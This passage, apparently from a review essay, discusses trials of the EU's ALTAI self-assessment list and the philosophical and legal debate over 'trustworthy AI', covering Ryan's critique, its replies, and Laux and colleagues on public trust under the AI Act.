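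Most of the questions applied, including all those on security, accuracy and safety, but Borg and colleagues concluded that existing car-industry certification would largely answer the questions in these three areas. A supplier that followed the industry's standards would probably build much the same brakes without ALTAI. This partly supports the Edmonton group's comparison with aviation, since the questions were easiest to answer where engineers already had standards.

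ALTAI seems to have had more influence on the data. The plan included consulting elderly people, wheelchair users, ethnic minorities and children about data collection, and giving drivers a way to report bias or privacy problems through the car maker. The team most wanted help with the fairness section. One question there requires developers to define fairness, but the list offers no definitions to choose from, so Company X wrote its own.

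A company that assesses its own system can drop an entire requirement without being challenged. Borg and colleagues marked several groups of questions as not applicable, including those on accessibility, user relationships and redress. They also dismissed every question on society and the environment, arguing that a braking system like SMIRK has only marginal effects on either. They dismissed these questions too quickly, because one planned version would retrain its network every night in every car, using energy that the team could estimate. The supplier could also have asked what happens to pedestrians whom the network often misses.

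The team recommended separate versions of the list for different stages of development and different industries, much like the tailored lists the experts had promised in their draft.

Radclyffe and colleagues reviewed ALTAI and found that it doesn't adjust its scores for risk, so it sets the same standard for software that assigns airline seats as for software that flies the plane. It recommends that companies first assess the impact on fundamental rights, but a bad result doesn't affect the score. The tool also doesn't explain how much each answer counts. Radclyffe and colleagues still consider it a big improvement on lists of principles, mainly because it gives organisations a place to start. They also favour independent audits.

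Later trials have produced mixed results. According to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies* (2023), partners in the European project SHAPES found ALTAI reliable and easy to use. But *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* warns that simple yes-or-no answers to the tool's 63 questions are not enough, because some questions require deep knowledge of fundamental rights or cybersecurity. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025) describes an industrial trial in which a system scored lowest on human oversight and on social and environmental well-being, yet the tool recommended no improvements for either.

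*Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) shows how little developers can change in response to a low score. The developers of AgeX, which estimates people's ages from dental X-rays, assessed it with ALTAI, and human oversight received the lowest score. They responded by adding a disclaimer saying that they respect human autonomy. A disclaimer is one of the easiest changes to make, and it doesn't by itself make a wrong estimate easier to overrule. They set out general aims for the environment, which scored almost as low, and decided that the other five requirements needed no further changes.

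*Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems for Health* (2025) describes how user feedback revealed a problem with an X-ray system that the developers' own ALTAI answers had missed. The developers had judged that the system fully met the requirement on human agency and oversight, because its interface told users that they were dealing with AI. But when radiologists and other specialists rated its diagnoses and explanations, they did not fully trust it. The developers therefore sent the system back for more work and declared it unfit for use in the meantime.

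None of these projects compared a team that used ALTAI with a similar team that didn't, so its effect on a typical system is unknown. The published examples probably make it look more effective than it is, since teams that complete the list and write about it are likely to care more about ethics than most.

Practitioners still describe the problem much as Mittelstadt did in 2019. RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on earlier research programmes and an April 2025 workshop of researchers, policymakers and industry leaders. It reports broad agreement on principles but persistent difficulty in applying them, especially in regulated fields such as health care and law. General toolkits often lack the detail the AI Act requires, audits cost more than many small firms can afford, and many AI professionals see governance as a burden. Participants also warned about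 superficial "box-ticking". The paper is not a survey, and its publishers work professionally on responsible AI, but they have little reason to exaggerate the failings of their own field's tools.

RAi UK concludes that people still have to link principles to things engineers can measure, case by case. Some researchers have started doing this with companies, as Mittelstadt recommended. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, paired academics with industrial partners on six European projects to write guidance for each.

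## The dispute over trust as the goal

Some critics think trust is the wrong goal, and would object to the guidelines even if every company followed them. The EU's expert group called trust the "bedrock of societies" and wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the people and organisations that design and use it, and the wider system of people, rules and institutions around it. Hardly anyone objects to trusting an organisation that deserves it, so the philosophical dispute is about trusting the technology.

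Trust was a minority theme in AI ethics when the guidelines appeared. Jobin and colleagues found it in only 28 of their 84 documents, and they asked whether fostering it was desirable, since people who trust a system may scrutinise it less. Thomas Metzinger went further by calling trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", which implies that nobody can trust a machine. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the most detailed case for that view.

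### Ryan's argument and a missed melanoma

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check photographs of moles. The tool classifies a patient's mole as harmless, the doctor sends her home, and a year later another doctor discovers that it is a melanoma. Ryan would say that the patient could rely on the tool, but that any trust she placed in it was misplaced from the start.

Ryan identifies five marks of trust between people and thinks AI can meet only the first three:

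1. Confidence. The patient expects the tool to give the right answer. Many people lack confidence in AI, but Ryan points out that people once lacked it in trains and telephones too.
2. Competence. The tool must be able to tell a melanoma from a harmless mole, which Ryan regards as an engineering problem.
3. Vulnerability. The patient suffers if the tool is wrong.
4. Possible betrayal. A friend who reveals a secret betrays us, whereas a lift that breaks down is only a disappointment.
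5. A motive of goodwill or obligation. The trusted person acts because they care about us or because they owe it to us.

Motive is central to the argument. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict and rely on his behaviour, but they have no reason to call him trustworthy.

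Ryan then tests AI against three philosophical accounts of trust. On the rational account, trusting someone means calculating how likely they are to do what we want. The tool easily meets this standard, because its record gives the doctor a good basis for prediction. But Ryan argues that this is only reliance, since the account leaves out why anyone acts as they do. The account also fits some real cases badly, such as peace treaties between former enemies whose record gives little ground for confidence.

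On the affective account, trust requires goodwill, as when a good doctor is moved by the thought that a patient is counting on her. Programmers could make medical software display concern, but it would feel nothing if the patient fell ill. On the normative account, we expect the people we trust to do what they ought to, and we can blame them if they don't. A patient could reasonably blame a doctor who ignored a warning sign, but Ryan thinks it makes no sense to blame the software, because it cannot be morally responsible for anything.

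So AI satisfies only the account that Ryan does not count as trust. Excluding that account is the most disputable step in the argument, because economists often use "trust" in this calculating sense. Someone who shares their usage can reject Ryan's conclusion while accepting all of Ryan's factual claims about AI.

Ryan also expects the word "trustworthy" to do harm. If the hospital says that a trustworthy tool made a mistake, attention may shift from the people who built, tested and bought the tool to the tool itself, which can't be held responsible. Some philosophers think it unfair to blame developers for a system that learns and acts in ways they don't control. Ryan replies that a company is responsible for its product even when the product behaves unexpectedly, just as a carmaker is responsible when a fault in its self-driving software causes a crash. Ryan would therefore replace "trustworthy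 AI" with "reliable AI" and reserve trust for people and organisations.

A company could plausibly escape blame because its product was called trustworthy, but Ryan names no company that has. Ryan even quotes the guidelines' requirement for mechanisms to ensure responsibility and accountability. The example of the sexist employer also creates a difficulty for Ryan's alternative. A company that behaves well only because it fears fines is reliable at best, so regulation alone could not make organisations trustworthy in Ryan's sense.

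### Whether trust needs goodwill

Ryan argues that AI cannot be trustworthy because only something with goodwill or obligations can be, and AI has neither. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, agree that AI has neither but deny that trustworthy AI would need them. They argue that philosophers have wrongly modelled trust in AI on trust between people, and they propose a separate concept for each. Both kinds of trust require reliability and an ethical element, and both offer some assurance to a person at risk. For people the ethical element is goodwill or a sense of obligation, and for AI it is fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy.

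Zanotti and colleagues reach this view by asking what purpose the word serves in the guidelines. Accuracy and resistance to attack fall under only one of the guidelines' seven requirements, technical robustness and safety, so the experts evidently wanted a term that covered more than good performance. For example, tools for detecting skin cancer often match or outperform doctors in tests, but some do significantly worse on dark skin. Such a tool may miss a dark-skinned patient's melanoma because its developers trained it mostly on photographs of pale skin.

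This example helps them less than they suggest, because a tool that often misses melanomas on dark skin is unreliable for patients with dark skin. Transparency and accountability are better examples. The patient wants to know why the tool classified her mole as harmless and who will be held accountable for the mistake, and even a very accurate tool could leave both questions unanswered.

One could instead stretch "reliable" to include ethics. Zanotti and colleagues reply that this might reduce ethics to a design problem and so take responsibility away from people, and that reliance does not capture risk and vulnerability. Neither reply is convincing, because the label "trustworthy" could take responsibility away from people just as easily, and a patient who relies on a tool is vulnerable to its errors. Still, they are right that we can give "trustworthy" a special sense for AI if we define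 it. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* also treats this as a question of conceptual engineering, meaning that we should decide what we want a concept to do before we extend it to machines.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey both sides and define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility, commitment or goodwill. They show that even reliance is difficult to justify. Developers can try to explain how an AI tool reaches its answers, but the explanation often comes from a second program, which someone must also check. They can instead judge the tool by its testing, its technical robustness and the scientific debate about its methods. A tool could do well on all of these and still miss one patient's cancer, and it is unclear whether doctors would be entitled to keep relying on it.

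Durán and Pozzi discuss four proposals for the extra factor, each with its own problem:

- Starke and colleagues reject the premise that AI lacks anything like a motive. They credit it with a minimal kind of agency because of the part it plays among people. It is doubtful that such thin agency could make the tool answerable for a missed melanoma.
- Ferrario and colleagues reject the premise that trust needs goodwill or obligation. For them, a doctor trusts the tool once she relies on it without monitoring it. But they don't explain why ending the checks should turn reliance into something more.
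- Nickel keeps the idea that the tool *ought* to work, but places the obligation on its designers. The doctor may then really be trusting the designers.
- Sutrop agrees with Ryan that we can trust only the people and institutions behind such a tool. The difficulty is that designers cannot always foresee what a learning system will do.

Durán and Pozzi do not reject either of Ryan's premises. They call the sceptics' arguments convincing and conclude that the replies leave important issues unresolved. The proposal by Ferrario and colleagues also does not fit well with the guidelines. If trusting a system means no longer monitoring it, then requiring human oversight means requiring doctors not to trust it completely, and the definition of trust includes the loss of scrutiny that worried Jobin and colleagues.

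The guidelines do not depend on the strong sense of trust that Ryan attacks. Under the seven requirements, a system does not have to care about anyone or accept blame. A hospital could meet all seven with a tool that Ryan would call merely reliable. Under the accountability requirement, people are responsible, as Ryan wants. But the experts invited the objection by listing the technology itself among the things to trust while conceding that people do not usually call machines trustworthy. Ryan's criticism is a good reason to change the title, but it barely affects the requirements.

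The Guidelines' title is unlikely to change. In *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, Freiman (2022) does not dispute either of Ryan's premises but predicts that policymakers, engineers and investors will keep using the term, so correcting them would be a waste of effort. The prediction has held so far, as Article 1 of the AI Act promotes "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Freiman would rather see scholars study who holds power over AI and why people distrust it, since distrust can draw attention to injustice. *The Ethics of Terminology* (Deroy, 2023) examines legal, communicative and psychological reasons for keeping such phrases in official documents. Stamboliev and Christiaens would add a political reason, that the phrase helps hold a coalition together.

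### Acceptable risk and public trust

The European Commission had a practical reason to care about trust, as its 2020 White Paper described a lack of trust as "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) set the philosophical dispute aside and ask whether the law could produce the trust the Commission wanted. They consider only public institutions, where citizens often cannot choose another provider.

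Laux and colleagues mainly object that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and let providers market a high-risk system if its remaining risks were acceptable and it passed an assessment against the rules. Article 9(5) of the final Act keeps the test of acceptable remaining risk. Laux and colleagues find the same idea in the guidelines, where the experts wrote about preventing "unacceptable harm" and about conflicts with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

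Under the proposed AI Act, the developers who want to sell a system would mostly decide which risks are acceptable, and the people it makes decisions about would have no defined role. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) contrasts this reliance on experts with the more participatory approach that Laux and colleagues recommend. They also object to labelling a system trustworthy before anyone has used it, because they think the label must depend on continued checks and accountability. This objection is slightly unfair to the Act, which requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, although the developer still makes most of the judgements.

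Even a sound judgement about risk might not persuade the public. Earlier research found that people who trust the institutions managing a risk tend to find the risk more acceptable, but it did not establish whether trust leads to acceptance or acceptance leads to trust. If trust leads to acceptance, citizens would have to trust the AI Act before it could make them comfortable with AI.

To find out what creates trust, Laux and colleagues searched two research databases on 20 April 2022 for work on AI, trust and the public sector. They found 541 different papers, kept 109 after reading the titles, keywords and abstracts, and kept 71 after reading the full texts. Of these, 38 were mainly normative, meaning that they discussed what ought to make AI trustworthy, and 33 were mainly empirical. They then selected the 13 normative and nine empirical papers that dealt with citizens' trust, involved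 public institutions and treated trust as the outcome to explain.

The normative papers mostly recommended public accountability, including transparency, explanations, bias checks and a right to challenge decisions. The empirical papers only partly supported these ideas. In an American experiment, people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were less willing to take a case to an algorithmic judge. But in another study, people gave more weight to algorithms' forecasts than to those of human experts, and transparency made little difference. Japanese respondents trusted a government chatbot less on parental support than on sorting waste. A survey of people who had just used a Chinese tax robot found no significant link between using it and trusting the government.

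There was clearer evidence that human involvement increases trust. In another Japanese study, more people trusted a care plan prepared with AI when researchers assured them that a human was still involved in the decision. Laux and colleagues warn that this makes trust easy to manipulate, because the assurance might increase trust even if the human has almost no influence on the result.

None of the nine empirical studies studied EU citizens, and Laux and colleagues say that the results do not generalise to other times and places. The search predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so public attitudes may have changed a good deal since. The review justifies their conclusion that the Act's success in creating trust is uncertain, but it cannot show that the Act will fail.

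### Trusting the wrong fraud model

People may trust an untrustworthy AI system or distrust a trustworthy one. For example, a city might use a model to decide which benefit claims to check for fraud. The city has tested the model for bias, documented its data and trained caseworkers to overrule it, and the model meets every rule in the AI Act. Residents of a poor district may still distrust it because officials have treated them as suspects for years. Some may stop claiming benefits they are entitled to.

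Their distrust would be mistaken about this particular model, but not irrational. Laux and colleagues point out that groups that have faced discrimination can have good reasons to doubt credentials that others accept. They cite a real case in the Netherlands, where the use of algorithms to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods drew widespread criticism and ended. A certificate would do little to reassure people who remember that case. Evidence that the city corrects its mistakes and a say in how it uses the model might reassure them more.

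A second city might have a worse model and a more trusting public. Two of its districts have 1,000 claimants each, and 2% of claims in both are fraudulent. Investigators checked 600 claims at random in one district and 200 in the other, so they found about 12 frauds in the first and four in the second. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as honest, the model will learn that people in the first district are three times as likely to commit fraud. Investigators who follow its predictions will return to that district and find more cases, which will seem to confirm the predictions.

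The public might accept this because the model looks objective and the city promises that a caseworker reviews every decision, even if the caseworkers approve nearly all of them. Laux and colleagues cite research suggesting that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. Residents of this city ought to be asking more questions, so a campaign to increase their trust would make matters worse. Yet this city would still score higher than the first in a survey of public confidence.

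*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* offers a partial defence of the final Act's approach. Ordinary people cannot inspect a fraud model, so they need a substitute for inspection. The paper describes the CE marking, which high-risk systems must carry to show that they conform to the Act, as one such substitute. Because human regulators oversee the certification, people who rely on a marked system are not relying on the machine alone. This is a reasonable account of how people trust many products they don't understand. It is weaker for the fraud model, because its provider, like the maker of a recruitment tool, would normally check its own compliance.

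*Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act promotes trustworthy AI but sets no explicit policy goal for people's trust in each other or in institutions. On that reading, low public trust would not in itself mean that the Act had failed, though it would still hinder the Act's stated aim of promoting the uptake of AI.

People may also mean different things when they ask for trust. *The epistemologies of trust* distinguishes four worldviews, in which trust is mainly a matter of measurement, social relationships, power or everyday checking. In the second city, an engineer might point to the model's test results while a resident asks why the council keeps investigating her street. Better test results would not answer her question, particularly if they came from the same skewed investigations.
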